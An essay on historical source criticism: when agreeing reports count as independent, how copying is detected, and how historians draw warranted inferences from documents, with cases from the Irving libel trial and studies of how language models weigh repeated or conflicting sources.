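When both equations hold, we can multiply the reports' likelihood ratios. Suppose each of two reporters would name the tar store with probability 0.75 if the fire began there and 0.25 if it began elsewhere. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 3, so the two together have a ratio of 9.

Independent reports are still correlated. If H, the hypothesis that the fire began in the tar store, has a prior probability of 0.5, the probability of the second report is 0.5 before we see the first and 0.625 afterwards, because the first report makes H more likely. Two accurate reporters will often agree, so agreement alone is no sign of copying.

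People tend to overlook how likely documents would be to agree if the claim were false. In *Finessing Independent Attestation*, Lydia McGrew gives the example of two witnesses to a bank robbery whose descriptions both fit a man named Jones. If Jones is innocent and the witnesses are independent, they have described the same wrong man by coincidence, which is hard to believe. If both took their description from the same bystander, we would expect them to agree even if Jones is innocent.

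Two reports can be independent if a claim is true but not if it is false. Suppose that if the fire began in the tar store, two reporters each have a 0.75 probability of finding this out separately. If it began elsewhere, there is a 0.25 probability that somebody plants the tar store story and both reporters print it. Each report alone is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The two together are only 2.25 times as probable (0.75 × 0.75 / 0.25), so finding the second report makes the claim slightly less probable than it was after the first.

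In *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on intelligence work, Tucker rejects definitions of independence based on conditional probability and instead calls sources independent when no information passes between them. In his counterexample, a group of witnesses has sworn to keep a secret. An investigator persuades one to talk, then tells the others that somebody has talked but not what he said. Their later testimony depends on the first witness's but can still corroborate it. The conditional-probability equations can accommodate this case if E2 stands for what a witness says once he has decided to talk, because the first testimony affected only that decision.

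Sources can also be independent and still add little. Tucker describes how Israeli intelligence, before the 1982 invasion of Lebanon, relied on Maronite Christian sources who promised that the population would welcome Israeli troops as liberators. The losing side in a civil war has reason to promise this to any foreign power, so several people could make the same promise without conferring. Similarly, people who knew nothing about the fire might all have guessed that it started in the tar store, because tar burns well. If each source would name the tar store with a probability of 0.75 when the fire started there and 0.6 when it didn't, three independent reports would have a combined likelihood ratio of only about 2.

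Agreement is much stronger evidence when it is on something nobody would guess. Tucker points out that if two people who have had no contact each guess a seven-digit code, the probability that they match by chance is one in ten million. An investigator would still have to rule out that both gave a familiar number, such as a taxi company's. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) shows that testimonies with no weight individually can jointly support a claim if they agree on incidental details. Two reports that the fire began beside a broken lamp behind the third row of barrels would therefore be stronger evidence than two that only name the tar store.

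### Different words, one origin

Biblical scholars often call two texts independent when neither writer copied the other. McGrew argues that this is not enough, because both writers may have relied on the same people or the same oral tradition. For example, the philosopher William Lane Craig treats Paul's first letter to the Corinthians and the Gospel of Mark as separate evidence that Jesus's tomb was empty. Paul probably didn't take his wording from Mark. But he probably learned what he knew from the apostles, and the same apostles may have informed Mark, in which case an error of theirs could have reached both texts.

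Differences between two accounts don't prove that they are independent. Matthew and Luke tell very different stories of Jesus's birth but agree that it took place in Bethlehem. The New Testament scholar Michael Licona, who stresses that he is only speculating, suggests that both writers knew a short tradition and added details to make a better story. He thinks the shared core would still have several independent sources. McGrew replies that on this theory the core has only one source, because both writers took it from the same tradition and independently invented only the added details.

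Similarly, the *Courier*'s editor could have rewritten every sentence of the *Gazette*'s report instead of reprinting it, and added a strong wind and a weeping crowd. A program that looks for duplicate passages would then probably keep both reports, but the information about the tar store would still come from the harbour master.

Differences between accounts are useful when they result from separate access to the event. McGrew looks for variation that two vantage points would produce, and especially for accounts that explain each other without appearing designed to. Suppose a carter's bill charges for removing rope from the north end of the warehouse during the fire. A watchman's statement, written for another purpose, mentions that the tar store was at the south end. If the fire began there, which neither man needed to mention, his statement explains how anyone could still reach the rope.

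McGrew argues in *Evidential Diversity and the Negation of H* (2016) that varied evidence is valuable because it would fit together less well if the hypothesis were false. Variety is not a reliable substitute for checking for this difference in fit. Claveau and Grenier show in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that more diverse evidence does not always give a hypothesis more support.

Independence also depends on the claim. The *Gazette* and the letter are not independent evidence that the fire began in the tar store, because both rely on the harbour master. They could be independent evidence that he blamed the tar store, since a reporter recorded his account in 1847 and a copyist reproduced his letter in 1890. They would not be independent if the copyist had forged the letter using the *Gazette*.

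### How historians detect copying

The easiest cases are those in which a writer names a source. The *Gazette* names the harbour master as its informant, so a reader can trace its account to him, but the *Courier* doesn't name anyone. Nineteenth-century editors often reprinted other papers' stories without credit, so a historian can't take a missing acknowledgement as evidence of original reporting.

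Shared errors are often the best evidence of hidden copying. Suppose a newspaper has a 1 in 100 chance of misspelling the warehouse owner's name in one particular way. Two independent papers would both make that error with probability 0.0001. If one copied the other exactly, the probability would be 0.01, which is 100 times higher. Matching correct spellings favour copying by a factor of only about 1.01, because independent writers usually get the name right too. This is why Kujau's repetition of mistakes from a postwar edition of Hitler's speeches was so damaging to the case that the diaries were authentic.

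A shared order can also suggest copying. Matthew and Luke mostly present the episodes they share with Mark in Mark's order, and when they depart from it, they seldom do so in the same way. This is one reason most scholars think both used Mark. Order is better evidence of copying when the writer was free to choose it than when the events dictate it, since any account of a fire is likely to put the alarm before the arrival of the pumps. If the *Gazette* and the *Courier* both list the losses as rope, brandy, hides and candles, in that order, one list probably comes from the other or both come from a third.

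Shared errors and order can show that two texts are related, but historians need dates, acknowledgements or other evidence to tell who copied whom. They also ask whether the writers could have met or had access to the same papers, much as scholars of hadith (reports about Muhammad) check whether two chains of transmitters share a link. Langlois and Seignobos concluded that close agreement should make a historian more suspicious. They thought agreement proved more when it was confined to a few points in otherwise different accounts.

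Copying can be especially hard to recognise when a document cites a source that copied from it. In 2008 an American student, Dylan Breves, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as the Brazilian aardvark, a name he had made up. Newspapers repeated the name, and Wikipedia's article later cited one of them in support, as Eric Randall reported in *The New Yorker* in 2014. An entailment check would have passed that citation, because the newspaper did use the name. A reader who followed it would have found what looked like independent confirmation.

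Intelligence services have made a related mistake with more serious consequences. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, they had many testimonies about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. According to Tucker, tracing these testimonies back would probably have led to political organisations in the West instead of events in Iraq. Analysts mistook repeated information for separate confirmation, although this was not circular citation, since no source ended up confirming itself.

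### Three documents and one informant

The archival assistant wrote, "Three contemporary documents report this origin." Suppose the odds that the fire began in the tar store were even beforehand and that one report has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the three reports were independent, the odds would be

1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1

which is a probability of about 0.96. If one report is original and the others are copies, the odds are

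1 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 to 1

or a probability of 0.75. A copy has a ratio of 1 if the copyist would have reproduced the report whether or not it was true.

A copied report can sometimes add a little support. Suppose the *Courier*'s editor had local contacts and sometimes dropped stories they told him were false. If he would reprint a true report with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.6, his copy would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The *Gazette* and the *Courier* together would then give odds of 4.5 to 1. A historian would need some evidence that the editor checked such stories before counting his copy as added support.

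For reports that are partly dependent, there is a formula for how many independent reports they are worth:

effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

If k reports have errors with correlation ρ, they are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent reports. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) takes this formula from work by Clemen and Winkler in 1985. The formula assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution, that all the reports have the same error variance, and that every pair has the same correlation. With a correlation of 0.3, three reports count as 3/1.6, or 1.875, independent reports, and no number of reports can count as more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

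The formula suits repeated measurements, such as estimates of a harbour's depth, better than statements that are either true or false. If we still apply it to the tar store, the odds become 3 to the power of 1.875, or about 7.8 to 1. Shao and colleagues also give an exact model for yes-or-no reports, in which reports from one source share an underlying error and each add their own. With a ratio of 3 per report and a correlation of 0.3, that model gives about 6 to 1. Both figures are far below 27 to 1. But nobody could estimate the correlation from three documents, so a historian does better to find out who informed whom.

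The assistant's sentence is true if the letter is genuine and its 1890 copy counts as a contemporary document. It also passes the entailment check. But writers usually count documents only when the number matters, so a reader will infer that three people knew something about where the fire began. That inference turns 3 to 1 into 27 to 1. The assistant could have avoided it by writing, "The harbour master blamed the tar store, and two newspapers repeated his account." The same documents support that sentence, and it shows that there is only one informant.

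### The case against counting agreement

Hudson thinks that agreement on a single claim has no special value, even when people reach it by different routes. He argues that independence is too easy to achieve. Suppose a scientist repeats an experiment an hour later with the same equipment. If the result is true, the outcome of the first run doesn't change the probability that the second will find it, so the runs count as independent given the truth of the claim. The scientist could then push the claim's probability towards its upper limit by repeating the experiment, with hardly any thought about method, which Hudson considers absurd.

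The argument doesn't work against McGrew's definition, because the two runs are not independent if the claim is false. A faulty instrument that gave the wrong result once will probably give it again. Hudson mentions the condition for a false claim only later, when he discusses witnesses, and does not apply it when he returns to repeated experiments.

In that discussion, ten witnesses agree on the six characters of a taxi's licence plate. Salmon would take their agreement as strong evidence that they are right. Hudson imagines that the driver has a trick plate that displays a false number, so all ten are wrong. Here again the reports are dependent if the claim is false, because all ten witnesses would report the displayed characters whatever the real ones were. Their agreement is therefore poor evidence for the real number, although it is excellent evidence for the displayed one.

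In another of Hudson's examples, which is harder to dismiss, three people in the sixteenth century believe that the Sun goes around the Earth. One trusts the Church, one finds Copernicus unconvincing and one has read Ptolemy. None has copied another, yet all three are wrong. Someone who treats agreement as evidence can reply that evidence doesn't guarantee truth, since odds of 27 to 1 still leave a 1 in 28 chance of error. The three also shared a cause of error, because they all saw the same misleading sky from the same moving planet. But the example shows how hard such a cause can be to identify, especially for the people it misleads.

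Hudson recommends looking for coherence instead. If separate tests show that an object is sweet, white inside and crunchy, it is probably an apple. Each test adds a new property. For the warehouse fire, a historian might find the burial register, a surgeon's bill for treating burns, and a wage book in which three labourers' names stop after 12 March. Each records something different, and together they fit the claim that the labourers died in the fire.

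This is close to how historians often work, but documents that fit together must also have separate origins to corroborate a claim. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball gave German intelligence a detailed account of mobile weapons laboratories, and Tucker reports that officials believed it partly because it was so elaborate. No independent witness supported it, and one imaginative person can invent any number of details that fit together. The wage book, the bill and the register support the claim about the labourers only if they would be unlikely to fit together if the claim were false. This condition is very close to McGrew's requirement.

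Neither side thinks copying adds evidence, but they disagree about whether it is worth confirming a claim by a second reliable method. Hudson sees little point in confirming a claim with a less reliable method when a more reliable one is available, and would use the other method to learn something new. McGrew and Tucker are right about the arithmetic. A second independent report with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds from 3:1 to 9:1, and even a weaker one would raise them. Hudson's advice about where to look next is still sensible, because a historian who has the harbour master's account will probably learn more from the insurer's file than from another newspaper.

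### How language models combine repeated reports

A language model that writes from archives also has to combine reports, and copies can affect how it does so. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models with downloadable weights pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or organisation, and had the models choose between the two answers. They measured how much the probability of an answer changed when they attributed the tables to made-up sources. In general, the models gave most weight to government agencies, then newspapers, and least to individuals and social media users.

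The researchers then set a government table against a claim from social media and presented the claim in three ways:

- **Two users, two tables.** Two users each had a table with the same claim. All the models switched to the social media answer, and the preference moved by 33.9 percentage points on average.
- **Two users, one table.** Both names appeared above a single table. The models stayed with the government, and the preference moved by only 6.2 points.
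- **One user, two tables.** The same user's table appeared twice. All the models switched again, and the preference moved by 30.0 points.

Repeating a table had nearly as much effect as adding a second user, while adding a second name without a second table had little effect. The models seem to have responded to how often the claim appeared in the prompt rather than how many people had made it. Telling them to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't restore their original preference. Combining further training with a prompt about credibility reduced the effect by up to 79.2 per cent in one small model.

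Copies had almost no effect on accuracy in a study published in August, *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman, 2026). The researchers asked four models 1,900 questions about fictional events. The models could not know the answers from training, and got at most 4 per cent right without documents. The researchers then gave the models one document containing the answer, five identical copies of it, five paraphrases, or five documents of different genres, such as a news story and an encyclopaedia entry. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

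| Model | One document | Five copies | Five paraphrases | Five genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 53.2 | 52.5 | 56.7 | 77.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.6 | 66.3 | 67.3 | 86.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.6 | 72.1 | 71.6 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.9 | 68.2 | 67.7 | 80.1 |

The improvement with five genres is not evidence that the models recognise corroboration, because all the documents for a question describe the same made-up facts and none is based independently on a real event. Ross and colleagues attribute the improvement to the variety itself, but part of the explanation may be that some genres are easier for the models to use. On a larger set of questions that includes these, Gemma answered 82.4 per cent correctly from an encyclopaedia entry alone, slightly better than it did with all five genres. The smallest model did gain from having all five genres, since it scored only 70.1 per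 cent with an encyclopaedia entry.

Schuster and colleagues also tested three of these models, so the different results can't be due to the models alone. The tasks differed. Ross and colleagues' documents all supported the same answer, and the model only had to find it. A model that had missed it in one copy would probably miss it in the next. In Schuster and colleagues' study, the model had to choose between conflicting answers, and repeating an answer made the model more likely to choose it. Ross and colleagues also measured only whether answers were correct, so copies could have made a model more confident without affecting their results.

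Shao and colleagues tested how well models weigh partly dependent reports when told how dependent the reports are. Each problem had a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources, with three reports from each. Each report had a 65 per cent chance of being correct. The researchers varied the correlation between reports from the same source from 0, where their errors were independent, to 1, where the reports were always identical. The prompt gave all these figures, so each of the 2,976 problems had an exact correct probability. The score was the squared difference between the model's probability and the correct one.

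Without help, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each came within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but one or two problems. The researchers then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. Both models followed this instruction, and when the reports' errors were independent, the models' average squared error rose from almost zero to 0.044, which corresponds to a typical error of about 21 percentage points.

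If all six reports agree and the prior odds are even, each report multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. Treating the six as independent gives odds of about 41 to 1, a probability of 98 per cent. Using one report from each of the two sources gives 3.4 to 1, or 78 per cent. Two reports from one source can have independent errors, as when a clerk counts the dead afresh on two mornings, and the instruction discards that evidence. The instruction did no harm to these two models when the reports were complete copies.

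The instruction had different effects on weaker reasoners. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreeing reports from one source, and treated three complete copies almost like three separate reports. The instruction made its answers worse when the reports were independent or weakly dependent, but better when they were strongly dependent. GPT-6 Luna often repeated the prior probability. It mostly failed to follow the instruction, but its answers still improved when the reports were independent.

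A gentler note worked better for the strong models and almost never made any model's answers noticeably worse. It said that a copy adds nothing, but a different report from the same source may add something. Both versions of the test depend on information that archives rarely have. With exact figures for dependence, Opus and Sol both matched the correct probability in all 998 problems. When Shao and colleagues replaced those figures with a verbal description, Opus matched it in 319 problems and Sol in 435.

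Together the studies suggest that copies do little harm when every document supports the same answer, but can mislead a model when documents conflict and the model doesn't account for the copies' common origin. Information about that origin may not be enough, since Zhang and colleagues found that some models could identify the better source and still ignore the difference. The models Schuster and colleagues tested are now old and had to answer without working through the problem, so current models may handle conflicts better.

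The warehouse case could easily produce a conflict of this kind. Suppose the archive also holds a letter in which the insurer's inspector traces the fire to the cookhouse. An assistant that retrieves the letter with the *Gazette* and the *Courier* has one document for the cookhouse and two for the tar store. A note about copies could help the model treat the newspapers as one report, but only if somebody has discovered that the *Courier* reprinted the *Gazette* and recorded this where the model can use it.

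## What a document shows beyond what it states

The inspector's letter and the newspapers disagree about where the warehouse fire began, but each names a place. Only the harbour master's letter says outright whether anyone died, and it denies any deaths. The best evidence against it is a burial register whose clerk never mentioned a fire. To use the register, a historian has to draw a conclusion that it doesn't state.

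### Questions the author never considered

*The Idea of History* (1946), by the British philosopher and archaeologist R. G. Collingwood, describes a method he called scissors and paste. The historian picks a subject, collects what earlier authorities stated about it, and copies the statements he accepts into his own account. Collingwood thought source criticism had improved this method without replacing it, because a critic who asks only whether a statement is true still either copies it or discards it.

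Collingwood wanted historians to start with a question and treat anything that survives as possible evidence for the answer. In his invented murder case, a rector's daughter confesses to killing a man named John Doe, and the village constable doesn't believe her. A scissors-and-paste historian would then discard the confession. The constable asks why she made it and infers that she may be shielding somebody, so the fact that she confessed helps the police even though the confession is false.

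The usual archival assistant finds passages on a subject and restates them, much like Collingwood's scissors-and-paste historian. The clerk who kept the burial register only had to record whom the parish buried and when. A historian can use the clerk's entries to answer a question about a fire, but has to supply the connection between the burials and the fire.

Tucker draws a related distinction in his 2025 book *Historiographic Reasoning*. According to Canals Riera (2026), in *Aviezer Tucker, Historiographic Reasoning*, truthful testimony transmits knowledge that somebody already had, while historians generate knowledge by combining several pieces of information to reach a conclusion more probable than any one of them. They first show that the pieces probably have a common origin, then work out how information travelled from that origin to the surviving evidence, and finally infer what the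 origin was like. In the warehouse case, a historian would first ask whether the burial entries and the newspaper reports go back to one event at the port or to two.

The evidence doesn't have to include testimony. Tucker's example is the hypothesis that Polynesians traded with America before Europeans arrived. It seems improbable at first, but becomes much more probable once we learn that Polynesians were already growing an American crop.

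### Small traces

Evidence of this kind is often trivial in itself. In *Clues* (1979), the Italian historian Carlo Ginzburg used Giovanni Morelli as his model, a nineteenth-century art critic who identified painters by how they drew earlobes and fingernails. Pupils and copyists imitated a master's famous features but paid little attention to these details, which each painter drew from habit. Morelli used them to argue that a Venus in Dresden, thought to be a copy of a lost Titian, was an original by Giorgione.

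Ginzburg compared Morelli with Sherlock Holmes and Freud, and traced the method to physicians, who infer a disease from its symptoms, and hunters, who infer an animal from its tracks. He thought historical knowledge was similarly indirect and conjectural. He accepted that nobody can reduce the skill entirely to rules, which makes its results harder to check.

Digitisation often removes such traces. Ginzburg points out that textual editors have long treated handwriting and paper as separate from the text. If the clerk had squeezed the three burial entries into a margin in different ink, a historian would conclude that he probably added them later and would want to know why. Text-recognition software could return the same words either way.

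### The parts of an inference

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin offered a way to set out such reasoning so that other people can criticise it. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), he considers the claim that Harry is a British subject. The evidence is that Harry was born in Bermuda, which doesn't entail the claim. Moving from the evidence to the claim requires a warrant, the background knowledge or rule that justifies the step. Here the warrant is that people born in Bermuda were generally British subjects, which is based on British law. Toulmin adds "presumably" to the claim to show how strongly the warrant supports it. A possible rebuttal describes when the warrant would fail, for example if both of Harry's parents were foreigners.

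The table applies Toulmin's model to the burial register.

| Part | In the warehouse case |
|---|---|
| Document | The register records the burials of three warehouse labourers on 14 and 15 March, "killed by accident at the quay". |
| Claim | The three labourers died in the warehouse fire of 12 March. |
| Warrant | When a port buries several workers within a few days of a fire at their workplace, and the clerk attributes their deaths to an accident there, they usually died in the fire. |
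| Backing | Other pages of the register show that fatal accidents at the quay were rare and that families usually buried their dead within three days. |
| Strength | Probably |
| Possible rebuttal | A second accident killed them, the warehouse stood away from the quay, or they died before 12 March. |

Each detail in the register makes some other explanations less likely. The dates make it unlikely that the men died weeks before the fire. The place matters if the warehouse stood on the quay, which a map of the port could establish. Their occupation gives them a reason to have been inside. No detail is enough alone, since many people died in March 1847 and many labourers worked at the quay.

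The earlier likelihood ratio of 30 depended on this warrant, because a ratio that high requires such entries to be rare if no labourers had died in the fire.

Evidence can defeat the inference in two ways, which the philosopher John Pollock called rebutting and undercutting. The harbour master's letter rebuts it by giving a reason to think the conclusion false, but does not challenge the warrant. Other pages of the register could undercut it by showing that the clerk wrote "at the quay" for every death in the port, including drownings a mile away. The entries would then no longer connect the men to the warehouse, though those pages would not show that the men survived the fire. A coroner's report that a crane chain had killed all three on 13 March would settle how they died.

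The assistant wrote "Three labourers died in the fire" and cited the register. It left out the word "probably" and the reasoning that links the register to the fire. A reader who opens the register will find no mention of a fire and may conclude that the assistant made the claim up.

### Himmler's telephone note

A London libel case shows what can happen when a writer's warrant is bad. David Irving, who wrote books about the Second World War, sued the American historian Deborah Lipstadt and her publisher, Penguin, for describing him as a Holocaust denier who distorted evidence. He lost in 2000. The judge explains at the start of his ruling (Gray, in *Trial Judgement*) that his job was to decide how Irving had treated the evidence, not what had happened in Nazi Germany.

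One document was a note that Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, made of a telephone call on 30 November 1941. At 1.30 p.m. he spoke from Hitler's headquarters to his deputy Reinhard Heydrich in Prague. The historian Richard Evans, an expert witness for the defence, gives all four lines of the note (Evans, in *Expert Report by Professor Richard Evans*):

| German | English |
|---|---|
| Verhaftung Dr Jekelius | Arrest of Dr Jekelius |
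| Angebl. Sohn Molotow. | Supposed son of Molotov. |
| Judentransport aus Berlin. | Jew-transport from Berlin. |
| Keine Liquidierung. | No liquidation. |

Nobody disputed that the note was genuine. In the 1977 edition of *Hitler's War*, Irving wrote that Hitler had summoned Himmler, who "was obliged" to telephone an order not to liquidate Jews. His introduction called the note "incontrovertible evidence" that Hitler had given this order. The book mentions the note at least sixteen times.

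The note is much narrower than that. *Transport* is singular (the plural would be *Transporte*), and *aus Berlin* limits it further, to Jews from one city. Hitler's name doesn't appear. The note has no verb, so even the most cautious reader has to supply one and assume that the last line belongs with the line above it.

Other documents show what Himmler was talking about. A train carrying Jews had left Berlin on 27 November and reached Riga, in German-occupied Latvia, on the day of the call. On 25 November an SS unit in Kovno, Lithuania, had shot 2,934 Jews from Berlin, Munich and Frankfurt, so Himmler had reason to expect the same in Riga. On 1 December he sent a message to Friedrich Jeckeln, the SS commander there, threatening to punish anyone who acted without authority against Jews resettled in the region. Evans infers from this that Jeckeln had decided on his own to kill the people on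 the train, and that Himmler had tried to stop him.

The call came too late, because the SS had shot everyone from the Berlin train a few hours earlier, along with thousands of Jews from Riga. Himmler objected only to the killing of the Jews from Berlin. According to Evans, he fully approved of murdering the local Jews, and Jeckeln had most of the survivors killed on 8 December, four days after meeting Himmler.

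Irving's claim about Hitler also needed a warrant, roughly that an order Himmler gave from Hitler's headquarters came from Hitler. Himmler's appointment diary counts against this warrant because it puts his meeting with Hitler at 2.30 p.m., an hour after the call. Irving replied that the two had probably spoken by telephone that morning. Evans answered that there was no evidence of such a conversation, and that the headquarters had several bunkers, so working there did not mean being with Hitler.

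Irving also pointed to an instruction of April 1942, in which Himmler told Heydrich from the same headquarters that there was to be no annihilation of gypsies. Irving inferred that this order came from Hitler and argued that the earlier one must have too. But he had no evidence that Hitler was behind the later order either, so it could not support his inference about the earlier one.

Gray accepted both of the defence's main criticisms, that the note concerned only Jews from Berlin and that nothing showed the instruction came from Hitler. He allowed that historians may speculate, but held that they must make clear to the reader when they do. Under this rule, Irving could have suggested that Hitler was involved and given his reasons, but could not claim that the note proved it.

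The note is good evidence that Himmler thought the SS might kill the people on the train, because nobody writes "no liquidation" about people who are in no danger. The German historians Martin Broszat and Eberhard Jäckel went further, arguing that if Hitler had personally spared one train, he must have known of a general policy of killing Jews on arrival. This is a strong reply to Irving because it uses his own reading of the note against him. It is weaker as an independent argument, since Evans reports that the Nazi leadership had apparently not yet settled the immediate fate of Jews deported from Germany, and that the SS killed some on arrival and let others live for a time. The killings in Kovno are enough to explain Himmler's warning without a general policy.

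Irving reported that the next day's telephone log contained an order that Jews were to stay where they were. The log reads *Verwaltungsführer der SS haben zu bleiben* ("administrative leaders of the SS have to stay"). Irving had read *haben* ("have") as *Juden* ("Jews"). He called this an innocent mistake, but Evans did not accept that explanation. An entailment check run on Irving's transcription would have found support for his claim, even though the log itself does not mention Jews.

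### When the literal reading is wrong

Officials sometimes choose words to hide what they are doing. In early 1943 Himmler's statistician, Richard Korherr, compiled a report on the "final solution", the Nazi programme to murder Europe's Jews. *Statistical Report on the “Final Solution,” known as the Korherr Report* (Korherr, 1943) lists the "transportation" of 1,449,692 Jews from the eastern provinces to the "Russian East". Below that, it lists 1,274,166 people who "transited through the camps" in the General Government, the part of Poland that Germany occupied but did not annex.

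An assistant could cite this report for the sentence "By the end of 1942, Germany had transported 1,449,692 Jews from the eastern provinces to the Russian East". The sentence matches the text exactly, but it is false because the SS had murdered almost all of these people.

The wording came from a letter of 10 April 1943, in which Brandt (1943), of Himmler's personal staff, told Korherr that Himmler did not want the words "special treatment of Jews" used at all. "Special treatment" was an SS term for killing. The letter gave replacement text about transportation and camps and allowed no other formulation. Korherr still left the term in the line that gives the total, as the Beate Klarsfeld Foundation's *The Holocaust and the Neo-Nazi Mythomania* (1978) points out. Jewish Virtual Library's *Compiling the estimates on numbers exterminated* describes the replacement phrases as officially approved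 camouflage, intended to mislead later readers.

A message that the SS officer Hermann Höfle sent in January 1943 confirms what "transited" meant. It also gives a total of 1,274,166, broken down among four camps. The SS had built three of them, Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka, to kill people, and it also carried out mass killings at the fourth, the concentration camp Majdanek.

This reading of the report depends on knowing how the SS used these words, and it doesn't fit every line. The same table lists the "evacuation" of 87,193 Jews to Theresienstadt and 6,504 to France. Theresienstadt was a ghetto where 49,392 people were still alive at the beginning of 1943. In those lines the word means deportation to a real destination, so a program that treated every "evacuation" as a killing would make new mistakes. Historians have to use other documents to decide what the word means in each line.

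### Two kinds of error

These cases show that an entailment check can reject a sound inference because its warrant is not in the cited text, or accept a literal reading that other evidence refutes. The table compares a check's probable results with a historian's probable judgments. The check's results are predictions based on how such checks work, and nobody has run this test.

| Claim | Cited document | Check | Historian |
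|---|---|---|---|
| Himmler wrote "no liquidation" below a mention of a transport of Jews from Berlin. | Himmler's note | Accepts | Accepts |
| Hitler forbade the killing of Jews. | Himmler's note | Rejects | Rejects |
| Himmler thought the SS might kill the Jews on the train. | Himmler's note | Probably rejects | Accepts |
| The SS spared the Jews on the train. | Himmler's note | May accept | Rejects |
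| Three labourers probably died in the fire. | Burial register | Probably rejects | Accepts |
| Germany transported 1,449,692 Jews to the Russian East. | Korherr's report | Accepts | Rejects |

The checks work well on the second row. A simple test would have caught Irving's central claim, because Hitler's name does not appear in the note. Many unsupported historical claims are probably as easy to catch.

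A developer who wanted the check to accept the register could loosen its standard towards the common-sense reading that Manning recommended. But a looser check would also be more likely to accept Irving's reading. The inferences about the labourers and about Hitler both go beyond their documents. They differ in the quality of their warrants, which depends on facts about burials in one port and the layout of Hitler's headquarters, and no single threshold can account for that difference.

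Giving the check more text would sometimes help. If it received Brandt's letter with Korherr's report, it could at least detect that somebody had dictated the wording. A large language model might also recognise the euphemism from its training, since historians have written so much about it. But a model is unlikely to know the private vocabulary of a provincial port office. If the developer follows the instructions that Rashkin and colleagues gave their raters, the check should not rely on such outside knowledge in either case.

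Cutting documents into passages can make the second kind of error more common. In 1945 the Allies secretly recorded General Walter Bruns, who had been stationed in Riga, talking to fellow prisoners. Bruns described a junior officer showing him a new order that prohibited mass shootings "on that scale". In the next sentence, the officer added that they were to be carried out "more discreetly". Irving relied on the prohibition and dismissed the rest as a sneering aside, and Gray found that he had perverted the sense of Bruns's account. If a retrieval system ended a passage between the two sentences, an assistant could make the same mistake without any motive, and its claim would pass a check against that passage.

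### Wikipedia's rule against new conclusions

Some people would prefer to allow no inferences of this kind. Wikipedia's policy on original research forbids editors to combine material from several sources to state or imply a conclusion that none of the sources states. In the policy's best-known example, an article may report both that the United Nations aims to keep the peace and how many wars have begun since it was founded. Joining the two statements with "but" implies that the United Nations has failed, so an editor needs a published source that draws that conclusion. The policy allows simple arithmetic, and it allows editors to use original documents for plain descriptions that any educated reader could confirm without special knowledge.

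The rule suits an encyclopedia that anyone can edit. Most contributors are anonymous, so readers can't judge an inference by the expertise of the person who made it. Editors who disagree can check whether a book contains a statement, but they have no agreed way to decide who has reasoned better about a burial register. The rule also stops people from using the encyclopedia to publish theories that no expert has reviewed. An editor could describe the four lines of Himmler's note and cite Evans for what they mean, but could not build a new theory about Hitler from the note and a plan of his headquarters.

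Wikipedia's rule against new conclusions works only if somebody else draws the inferences and publishes them. It also does not distinguish good inferences from bad ones. Irving's reading appeared in a published book, so an editor could have cited the book without breaking the rule. Wikipedia therefore needs separate policies on which publications are reliable and how much space to give minority views.

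The rule would exclude much of a historian's work. If nobody has published a study of the warehouse fire, a historian following the rule could report the harbour master's denial and the three burials, but could not conclude that the labourers died in the fire, or even place the two documents together to suggest it. The account would favour the harbour master, because it could include his direct denial but could not use the better evidence to challenge it.

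An archival assistant falls between the two. Its users often can't judge its reasoning, which favors Wikipedia's caution. But for many of its documents, no historian has published an interpretation, so an assistant that never combined documents would often repeat what some official had said about the question. Gray's requirement seems a better fit. The assistant could write, "The register doesn't mention the fire, but the dates, the place and the men's occupation suggest that three labourers died in it." A reader can then see that this is an inference and what it relies on.

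### How well models draw these inferences

A rule that lets assistants draw inferences is useful only if their models are good at it. Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compared five benchmarks of historical ability and found that they gave conflicting impressions. Scores fell sharply as the tests moved from questions that models could have seen in training to ones they could not, from Western to global history, and from multiple choice to open answers. Hutchinson concludes that the models are good at recognising patterns but still cannot reason historically. The first conclusion fits the evidence well, but the second is hard to extend to current systems because he submitted the paper in November 2025.

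*Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, from 2024, tests models on the difference between recorded and inferred facts. It uses a database in which experts described some 600 past societies. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page, each question asks whether a feature of a society was present, inferred present, inferred absent or absent. Among models from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 generations, balanced accuracy, which gives each of the four answers equal weight, ranged from 33.6 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B to 46 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo. Guessing would give 25 per cent. However, the models had to remember or guess how experts had classified the evidence without seeing the evidence itself, so a low score doesn't show that a model would misread a document it was given, such as a burial register.

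*Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a June survey, states that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, remain largely untested in history. At least one substantial test already existed. In April, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, gave 18 models, many of them reasoning models, 400 questions about China's imperial examinations. A language model marked the answers against 10,891 criteria written by historians, including some for evidentiary reasoning.

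The table shows results for six of the models. The overall score excludes a separate essay-writing task. The last column gives the share of the evidentiary reasoning criteria that each model met.

| Model | Overall score (out of 100) | Evidentiary reasoning criteria met (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 28.1 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.9 | 28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (reasoning) | 26.7 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning) | 14.1 | 21 |
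| GPT-o3 | 14.7 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (reasoning) | 13.0 | 15 |

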